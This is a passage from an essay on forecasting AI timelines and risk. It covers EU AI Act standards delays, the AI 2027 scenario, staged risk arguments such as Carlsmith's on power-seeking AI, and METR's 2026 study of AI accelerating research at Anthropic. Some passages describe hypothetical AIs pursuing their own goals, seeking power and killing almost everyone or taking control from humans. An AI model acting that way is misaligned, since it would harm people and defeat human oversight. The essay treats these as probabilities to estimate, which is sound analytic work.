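The August 2026 date therefore assumed that the standards would be ready. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them. A presentation from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, gives the original deadline as April 2025, though Euronews (2025) reported August 2025. According to the European Commission's renewed request, the two organisations told it in September 2024 about "significant delays". The new deadline was August 2026, the month the duties were to begin, so even if the organisations had met it, companies would have had no time to apply the standards.

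Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, attributed the delay to the complexity of the standards, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that existing international work did not cover. Much of this was foreseeable in 2023. A forecaster who had checked how long large committees usually take to agree on a new standard would probably have doubted the deadline, even without knowing anything about AI.

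In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the new target.

A month later, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) offered a way to stop relying on a forecast. The high-risk duties would begin a transition period after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support, such as guidelines, were available. They would begin by a final date even if the support was not ready. Without that date, anyone who could delay the standards could have postponed the duties indefinitely. But under the proposal, companies would not have known in advance when their duties began.

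Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, 12 months later. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun under the old schedule. Companies now know the dates, but the new dates again rest on the assumption that the standards will be ready in time.

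### OpenAI's four-year programme

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research programme called Superalignment. The company set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Ten months later, in May 2024, the programme's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power.

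OpenAI's four-year research plan failed because the company closed its Superalignment team before the July 2027 deadline, so nobody knows whether four years would have been enough. Planners often estimate how long a project will take to finish but not the chance that it will be cancelled first. Suppose a team is certain to succeed after four years if its company leaves it alone, but the company has a 15% chance of closing it each year. Its chance of success is then 0.85⁴, or 52%. For safety teams at OpenAI, 15% may be too low, since the company also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, although two closures are a small sample.

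In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build a system with the ability of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet the goal. OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use it for much of the remaining work. If the system planned for March 2028 is comparable, OpenAI now aims to have the tool eight months after the date by which it once hoped to finish all the work. The two milestones are not identical, and OpenAI defined both, so a planner who relies on the new dates needs an outside test of whether the company has met them.

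### A lead of months and a plan that needs years

Some plans rely on the leading AI developers staying far enough ahead to slow down and work on safety. Forecasters usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader was as capable as the follower is now. For example, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by 15 points a year, so a model 10 points behind the leader trails it by about eight months.

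Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about a year behind the best closed ones. The gap ranged from 5 to 22 months across benchmarks. In October 2025, it used the index to estimate an average gap of about three months. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The estimates cover different models and periods, so the change from a year to three months doesn't prove that open-weight developers caught up that fast. All of them predate the newest models. They may also understate the gap, because a company may have better models it hasn't released and a follower that trains for the benchmarks can look closer than it is.

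Still, all of these averages are far below two years. Although the seven-month gap has lasted since 2023, a leader that stopped today would lose its lead in about seven months if the follower kept up its pace. A plan that needs the leader to stop for two years would have to gain the other seventeen months by slowing the follower down or getting it to stop too.

The measured gap would be a poor guide if AI began to speed up the leader's research. Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead and progresses three times as fast as before for a year, while the follower continues at the old pace. The leader makes 36 months of progress at the old pace and the follower makes 12, so the lead grows to 31 months. The leader could then stop for two years and still be ahead.

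But if the follower also triples its pace at that point, it can cover those 31 months in just over ten. The plan then depends on only one company having the acceleration, despite theft, staff changing jobs and rivals making the same discoveries. A forecaster has to estimate the chance of this separately, because a measured gap between models contains almost no information about it.

### Checking an estimate of duration

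Anyone given a median end date for a project should also ask for the date by which the forecaster is 90% sure it will be over. A median of 12 months and a 90% date of 14 months imply an unusually predictable project. Even the 90% date is likely to be too early if it comes from the people doing the work. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. It is safer to take the 90% date from a reference class of similar projects and have the project's staff justify any earlier one.

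When estimating how long a phase such as a pause will last, it helps to list what could end it early and give each cause its own hazard. Suppose a forecaster considers only a change of government, gives it a yearly hazard of 4%, and concludes that a pause has an 82% chance of lasting five years. A colleague then points out that a court could strike the pause down (2% a year) or that inspectors could catch a country cheating (3% a year). If the three causes are independent, the total hazard is about 9% a year, and the chance of lasting five years falls to 63%.

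An organisation's own record is often the most relevant reference class, even when it is small. CEN and CENELEC originally had 23 months to write the AI Act's standards, from May 2023 to April 2025. In October 2025 they set a new target of the end of 2026, about 14 months away. If they meet it, the work will have taken 43 months, 1.9 times as long as first planned. If the remaining work overran by the same factor, it would take 27 months and finish in January 2028, a month after the duties for stand-alone systems begin. One earlier delay is thin evidence, and the exceptional measures may well speed up the drafting. But a company preparing for December 2027 would be unwise to assume it will have the standards in time to use them.

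## When one condition grows into a whole scenario

Once planners have a date for a milestone, they want to know what happens next, and each answer usually assumes that the earlier ones were right. A forecast that began with one condition can end up depending on a dozen. This happened in the AI 2027 scenario, where it is easy to trace because the AI Futures Project published the underlying forecasts separately.

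### From a coder in March 2027 to superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a superhuman AI coder by March 2027, and its AI then speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent in December. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and AIs pursuing their own goals kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and humans stay in control.

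The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes it arrives in March 2027 and forecasts three later milestones. For each gap between milestones, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI's help or more computing power for training. It then simulates how much faster the work would go with AI's help, which grows along the way.

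| Milestone | Date in the story | Median if the coder arrives in March 2027 | 80% interval | Speed-up of software research | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | Assumed | 5x | 4 years (15% chance of none) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25x | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250x | 95 years |
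| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000x | |

The figures in the last column add up to 118 years, and in the forecast AI does that work in about 13 months. The later dates therefore depend heavily on the speed-ups, which the forecasters estimated from their own reasoning and surveys of AI researchers. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

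The 80% interval also widens from one year to more than seventy in three steps. Even if the coder arrived on time, the forecasters put the chance of superintelligence by December 2027 below 50%, and the chance that it would not arrive this century at 10% or more.

The median date of April 2028 for superintelligence assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, so quoting it without that condition misstates the forecast. Eli Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, so his unconditional median for superintelligence had to be later still. But adding three years to every date in the table wouldn't correct it. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that most obstacles to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also prevent a superhuman coder in 2027. A coder that arrived on time would therefore be evidence that the next step was feasible too, while a late one might mean that AI research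 was harder than they had thought. But a company that reached the milestone in 2030 would probably have far more computing power. The forecaster therefore has to recalculate the later steps for each possible arrival date of the coder.

### Putting a price on the path

The probability of a path is the probability of its first step, multiplied by the probability of each later step given all the steps before it. Here is how a reader might price the racing ending, with invented numbers:

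| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of the path so far |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman coder by the end of March 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | 40% | 6% |
| The AI's goals conflict with its developer's | 70% | 4.2% |
| The company keeps racing | 60% | 2.5% |
| The AI has the particular goals in the story | 15% | 0.4% |

The last step is a real example of added detail. In the story, AIs come to value things like knowledge and influence, which are useful for almost any purpose, for their own sake. Lifland told AXRP that the team had given this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

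Few decisions depend on all five steps, so the 0.4% isn't a good reason to dismiss the whole story. An official considering whether to make companies test for conflicting goals doesn't need to know exactly what those goals would be, and it doesn't matter much to her whether the danger comes in 2027 or 2029. She should leave out the last step and estimate the chance that the other four all happen at any time the law is meant to cover, which could be far higher than 2.5%.

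Writers can't make a scenario realistic by choosing the most likely event at every point, either. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include such an event, but the chance of at least one over three years is 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶). He thought the team should perhaps have included more extraordinary events, even though critics would then have attacked whichever ones it chose.

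### How a most likely year became a failed prediction

From the start, the AI 2027 website had a footnote explaining that the story was set in roughly the authors' most likely year, not at their median estimates, and in November 2025 they added a note to the main text. But they had also called the scenario their "best guess" and named predictive accuracy as their goal, so journalists had some reason to treat the year in the title as a prediction.

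In January 2026 many outlets reported that the prediction had been pushed back. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Daniel Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The article mentioned further down that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) said only that he had adjusted his prediction. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* called 2027 a "central estimate", which most readers would take to mean the median.

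*AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went further, describing the authors as "going back on their predictions". It also said Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027, three years before humanity dies out in one of the story's two endings, and didn't mention that humanity survives in the other.

Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but by less than it appeared when measured from 2027. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Although its new website labeled the default dates as based on Lifland's inputs, some newspapers took them for Kokotajlo's, so the project changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

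The amount of detail helps explain why the story kept its date after Kokotajlo's median had moved. Lifland told AXRP that setting the story in 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, whereas the team could easily adjust its computing-power figures. Changing the date is harder because it determines what every character knows and does.

### Why a longer story feels more likely

Adding a step to a story can make it more convincing, but never more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

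One group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every future where both happen. But the invasion supplied a reason for the break, and the analysts rated the combination more than three times as likely. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

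Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them gave contradictory answers. An analyst who saw both might have noticed the problem. The wording of the question also affects how often people make the error. In another of the paper's experiments, about a health survey, 65% of participants made it when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. Someone judging a scenario can likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures each step happens.

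Philip Tetlock reports a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to work through scenarios for countries such as Canada and Japan. As they imagined each possible future in more detail, they gave it a higher probability, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The flexible thinkers he called foxes were otherwise the better forecasters, but they showed this effect most strongly because they could see how almost any story might come true.

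The usual alternative to a single scenario is to publish several. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, gives each of its five scenarios two endings and lists the assumptions behind each scenario. A reader is less likely to mistake one of ten endings for the forecast, but may find all ten plausible and overestimate the probability of each. The remedy is to assign the endings probabilities that add up to 100%, including one for "none of these".

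Lifland's team chose a story partly because it makes the subject feel more pressing and real than an abstract argument does. A reader who had never taken the possibility seriously may make a better estimate as a result. But the Istanbul analysts also gave higher estimates when they read a more vivid story, and they did so for a bad reason.

### When multiplying gives too low an answer

A reader who has learned to distrust long scenarios can dismiss them too readily. If a catastrophe requires five independent stages, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

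Now suppose there are two kinds of world, equally likely, and nobody knows which kind this is. In one, AI is hard to control and each stage has a 95% chance. In the other, each has a 65% chance. The average for a stage is still 80%, but the chance of all five is now

$$0.5 \times 0.95^5 + 0.5 \times 0.65^5 \approx 0.44$$

The chain is a third more likely than before because each stage that happens is evidence of being in the dangerous kind of world:

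| Stage | Chance, given that all earlier stages happened |
|---|---|
| First | 80% |
| Second | 83% |
| Third | 85% |
| Fourth | 88% |
| Fifth | 90% |

Multiplying these five figures gives the correct 44%. The mistake was to use 80% for the fifth stage after four successes had shown it was too low.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples was the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each. But if Trump survived the first four, that would show that commentators had misunderstood the voters, and his chance of surviving the fifth would be much better than even. Yudkowsky adds that people hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100% and forget routes to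 the outcome that skip a stage. All of these habits lower the final estimate, and listing more stages lowers it further.

In AI safety, the usual example is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher, divided the argument into six premises about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability on condition that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
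|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build a version that does but is still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
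| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Moderate changes to the premises are enough to produce such an increase. Raising both of the 40% figures to 60%, for example, gives 12%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, suspected that Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares's own overall estimate was well above 50%.

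The defence of staged arguments is that multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the inputs is wrong, and listing the premises helps people find it. Soares and a sceptic who disagree about the 5% can compare their answers to the third premise, which they couldn't do if each had offered only a gut feeling. Naming the fallacy doesn't show that anyone has committed it. Carlsmith estimated each probability given the earlier premises, so a critic has to say which of his figures is too low and why. Many outcomes are also unlikely because they need several things to happen.

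One way to test for the fallacy is to break down the opposite outcome too. Someone who gets 33% for a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of five stages can list five things that must go right to avoid it, and multiply those probabilities. If that also gives 33%, the two outcomes add up to only 66% when they should add up to 100%, so some of the stages either were given probabilities that are too low or aren't necessary for the outcome.

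Handling the dependence between stages properly is harder. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. With five inputs, there are ten pairs that might be related, and with ten inputs there are forty-five. Estimating all these relationships can add more uncertainty than it removes, which the researchers take as a reason to use fewer inputs. A forecaster can often capture most of the dependence by naming one shared cause, such as how hard AI is to control, and calculating the chain separately for each version of that cause, as in the two-worlds example.

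### The case for publishing one path

AI 2027 argues that describing a whole path made its writers notice questions they would otherwise have missed. Its second ending supports this. Lifland told AXRP that the writers had tried for some time to write a good ending in which making AI safe required a slowdown of more than two or three months, but they could not find political events that would realistically allow one. The published ending therefore relies on luck. A general statement that governments should slow down if necessary would have hidden that problem.

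A specific story also gives critics something to correct. The authors offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios and expected that people could judge years later who had been right. Before publishing, they had run about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

The argument against writing a whole scenario is that many readers remember only the date. AI 2027 has a second ending partly to keep its authors from looking overconfident, but the two endings split only in late 2027, after AI has fully automated coding. They show uncertainty about what people would do with such an AI but not about when it would arrive, which newspapers misreported. A second version set in 2032 would have done more to prevent that. The Centre for Future Generations varies the speed of progress between its scenarios, so its readers can't come away with a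 single date.

Publishing one detailed path seems worthwhile on balance when its authors want experts to find mistakes in it, because vague claims are hard to correct. But the benefit goes mainly to people who read the supporting forecasts, while misunderstanding spreads among those who see only a headline. Authors can reduce that misunderstanding by displaying a few numbers prominently.

### What to print beside the story

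A scenario should come with the probability of its main path, the median date for its first major milestone, and a statement of which later steps the authors calculated on the supposition that earlier ones had happened. Using the invented 6% from the pricing table and Lifland's real median, a note under the title of AI 2027 could have read:

> We think the main path of this story, in which a superhuman coder arrives by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year, has about a 6% chance of happening. Our median date for the coder is 2030. We calculated all later dates by assuming that it arrives in March 2027. If it does, our median date for superintelligence is April 2028, and there is at least a 10% chance that superintelligence will not arrive this century.

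With this note, a reporter in January 2026 could have compared the old median with the new one. Readers would also have known that if March 2027 passed without a superhuman coder, they should stop using the story's later dates and ask the authors for a new calculation, but keep any warnings that don't depend on the year.

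## Testing how far the conclusion depends on the assumption

A forecast can state all its assumptions and still leave readers unsure which of them matter. Sensitivity analysis means changing what goes into a forecast and recording how much the result changes. A planner can change one input, change the shape of the growth curve, leave out a source of evidence, or check whether a new observation falls within the range the model allowed. All four tests can help judge a November 2026 report on the AI company Anthropic, which led several forecasters to move their dates earlier by a year or more.

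### Changing one input

The forecast combined three inputs to give a 35% chance of no superintelligence by the end of 2035. In the table, each input varies across an invented range that informed people might defend, while the other two stay at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the United States and China sign an agreement | 50% | 30–70% | 25–45% |
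| Chance of no superintelligence if they sign | 60% | 40–80% | 25–45% |
| Chance of no superintelligence if they do not | 10% | 5–30% | 33–45% |

Suppose a ministry will pay for a ten-year research programme only if the forecast is at least 30%. The ministry can ignore disagreement about the third input, because the forecast stays above 30% throughout that input's range. The first input, the chance p of an agreement, could change the decision. The forecast is 0.1 + 0.5p, which reaches 30% when p is 40%. The ministry's advisers therefore need to agree only on whether p is at least 40%.

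The comparison is valid only if the ranges are equally plausible. Moving every input up and down by 10% treats a well-measured input as if it were as uncertain as a guess. Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of changing several together. If the chance of an agreement is 30% and the chance of no superintelligence under it is 40%, the forecast falls to 19%, lower than any figure in the table.

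### Changing the shape of the curve

Two curves can fit past data about equally well and still diverge later, as titotal's did. The invented index below shows how. Today it stands at 150 and is rising by 15 points a year on all three curves.

| Years from now | Straight line | Quadratic curve | Hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 157.5 | 158.0 | 158.3 |
| 1 | 165 | 167 | 169 |
| 4 | 210 | 242 | 450 |
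| 5 | 225 | 275 | Infinite |

A forecaster can use any of these curves to predict a date within a year, but has to justify the choice for a date five years away. A good fit to past data is weak justification, because flexible curves can fit almost anything.

A better test is whether a curve predicts data the forecaster held back. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to eight curves and four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier models and predicted the scores of later ones, mainly those from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

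Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect.

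A forecast depends heavily on whether progress switched once to a steeper line or is still accelerating. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. A six-month test has little power to determine one. In the invented example, the curves are less than one point apart after six months, while Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro's score an interval of almost seven points. The study is good evidence that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but weak evidence that it will keep speeding up.

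The measurements also depend on a statistical model. METR estimates an AI model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2026, Alexander Barry analyzed in METR's *Notes* how the choices behind such estimates affect them. A correction that month lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

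Even a small error in the latest models' horizons changes the slope of the trend as well as its level. Suppose one model has a horizon of 50 minutes and another, a year later, has 400 minutes. The horizon has doubled every four months, and at that rate it would reach 2,000 working hours in another 33 months. If the newer model's horizon is actually 320 minutes, the doubling time becomes 4.5 months and the wait 38 months. Lowering both horizons by 20% would add only about one month to the original 33.

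### Leaving out one source

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch index (AECI). Those scores rose in a straight line until Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reported that fitting a new line from the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 onward raised the estimated growth rate from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.86-fold increase. Without Mythos Preview, the old line would still have fit the scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd said it was too early to tell, because the jump came from a single model and an unusually large increase in that model's training computation might explain it.

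Epoch's researchers ran this test systematically by removing observations from the data, one at a time or in blocks, and checking whether the best curve changed. They kept a curve on their list of plausible curves if it beat the original best curve in at least 5% of these trials.

Sources that share an origin, like the Anthropic data behind the AI Futures Project's three anchors, need to be removed together, because removing only one may barely change the result. Staff surveys are an obvious candidate for removal. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) considered the company's survey little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

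### Giving the model a new observation

When a new measurement arrives, a forecaster who has run a simulation can keep only those runs that match it and calculate the forecast again from what is left. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 runs match the measurement:

| Growth of AI's help with research | Runs | Matching runs | Chance of the milestone by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 500 | 5 | 2% |
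| Medium | 400 | 35 | 30% |
| Fast | 100 | 60 | 90% |

Fast-growth runs make up 10% of all runs but 60% of those that match the measurement. If the matching runs are otherwise typical of their kind, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2028 rises from 22% before the measurement to about 65% among the matching runs.

The number of matching runs is also a check on the model. Here a tenth of them matched, so the measurement was unlikely but possible under the model. If only two runs had matched, the new forecast would depend on two strange combinations of inputs, and the forecaster should suspect the model.

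Deciding beforehand what a surprising result would mean makes the result harder to explain away. Before METR's study of Anthropic, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* committed its author to expecting advanced AI substantially sooner if the productivity gain proved much higher than he thought.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR staff spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data. They held about 15 interviews and saw figures for training computation, headcount, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

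Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most staff on the project shared this view, but considerable disagreement remained.

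METR had not assumed such an acceleration would happen, because research usually runs into diminishing returns and progress also depends on computing power. Doubling the pace should therefore require a remarkable increase in something else. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

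METR's 1.9x acceleration figure changes fairly little when the newest evidence is left out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7x, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the unreleased models' codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and says their training runs ended between July and October. The acceleration figure no longer depends on Mythos Preview alone, as it did in the spring.

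The estimate is more sensitive to the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. The low end is well below the 95% interval because the interval covers the noise in one analysis, not the choice between analyses. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

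Leaving out the staff polls changes the conclusion little. Employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these quick answers as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, overall progress might only double, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster staff can't supply.

### From 2x to 1.7x

Five days later, the AI Futures Project used METR's figures to revise its forecasts. For this it needed an estimate of the AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI itself speeds up AI progress compared with the historical pace. Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7x.

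The estimate is easy to check. If separate causes multiply the pace of research, and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, then

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74 \qquad 2^{0.2} \approx 1.15 \qquad 1.74 \times 1.15 \approx 2$$

AI alone would make progress 1.74 times as fast, and everything else would make it 1.15 times as fast. A simpler reading of "80% of the acceleration" is 80% of the extra 1x, which gives 1.8x. The two readings differ little at 2x, but at 3x the first gives 2.4x and the second gives 2.6x.

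This 1.7x should not be confused with the 1.7x for Haiku 5.5, which was the growth of benchmark scores from all causes.

### The futures that matched

Lifland and colleagues then returned to the AI Futures Model. They left its input ranges as they were and kept only the runs in which the AI-attributable acceleration was 1.7x in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, only three months away. They compared this with several methods that don't need the full model:

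| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulated runs with 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Simulated runs that also had 1.2x in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much research AI gains for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
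| Exponential growth in the productivity gain that staff report | Mid-2028 |

A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson also pointed to 2027, on the condition that AI can keep accelerating through better software alone.

Adding the May value delays the date because it makes recent growth look slower. In runs that match both values, the gain from AI rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. The typical run that matched only the November value had grown faster, so it reached the milestone sooner. The extra data point removed the most extreme futures, which is a reason to condition on a series of past values where one exists.

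In the median case among the matching runs, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which outsiders could test separately. METR heard at Anthropic that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by doing research on its own. Both can be true, because a company may keep people in charge of a capable assistant. But if tests showed that AI still chose experiments badly, the February date would lose most of its support even if the 1.7x were correct.

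The forecasters' move to 2027 was large, since in August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They called METR's report the biggest reason for the change, and warned that they had written their update quickly and might have made modelling errors.

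### An update or a new model

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November.

A forecaster who kept full confidence in that model shouldn't have moved all the way to 1.7x, because METR's estimate is uncertain too. The table below illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. The second column shows the model's predictions, and the third shows how well each speed-up would explain METR's findings, compared with 1.7x.

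| AI-attributable acceleration | Chance before METR's report | Relative fit to METR's findings | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.2x | 80% | 0.15 | 50% |
| About 1.4x | 16% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1.7x or more | 4% | 1 | 17% |

The findings fit 1.7x best, but 1.2x started out so much more probable in the model that it is still the more likely value. Someone who accepts 1.7x as a fact and then selects the matching runs rejects the model's starting probabilities but still relies on the model for what happens next.

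That can be defended if the error was in a single input, such as how good AI already was at research, but not if the model misrepresented how AI's help turns into faster progress, because the same error would affect the months after November. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both the inputs and the model's structure. Their analysis was preliminary, and they reached no strong conclusion.

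Events that a good model gives less than a 4% chance do occasionally happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that this model was broken. Still, the forecasters needed a new model more than a filtered version of the old one, and the February date deserves less weight than the other dates in the table. Without it, the dates run from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The milestone will still probably come in 2027, but a shorter delay would now be enough to overturn that conclusion.

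### The low and high ends of METR's range

The table below shows the acceleration attributable to AI, recalculated across METR's whole range and for different shares of credit to AI. The last column shows how much progress Anthropic would make between 10 November 2026 and the end of 2027 if its overall pace stayed constant, measured in months of progress at the historical pace.

| Overall pace | AI's share 60% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% | Months of historical progress by the end of 2027 |
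|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.3x | 18 |
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.7x | 2.0x | 27 |
| 3x | 1.9x | 2.4x | 3.0x | 41 |

At the low end, AI's contribution is no larger than the 1.2x that Lifland and colleagues used for May, so there is no longer a case for rapid growth since then. Without further acceleration, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027 only if it was already no more than about 18 months away at the historical rate of progress. The forecast would then depend mainly on the trends in automated tasks and reported productivity. Anthropic supplied the data for both, and the productivity trend relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

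At the high end, the milestone could be 41 months of historical progress away and still arrive in 2027 without any further acceleration. The forecast would then depend on whether higher benchmark scores bring better research judgment and whether the company has enough data and computing power, rather than on a feedback loop in which better AI keeps speeding up research. Because 2.4x is even further than 1.7x from what the August model predicted, that model's later dates would deserve even less trust.

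These calculations keep the distance to the milestone fixed, so they understate the gap between the two ends. In the simulation, a smaller speed-up also suggests that today's AI is less capable at research and therefore further from the milestone.

The overall pace affects the result more than AI's share does. Raising the share from 60% to 100% moves the middle row from 1.5x to 2x, while raising the pace from 1.3x to 3x moves the 80% column from 1.2x to 2.4x. The pace also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

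### Benchmarks, one company and missing evidence

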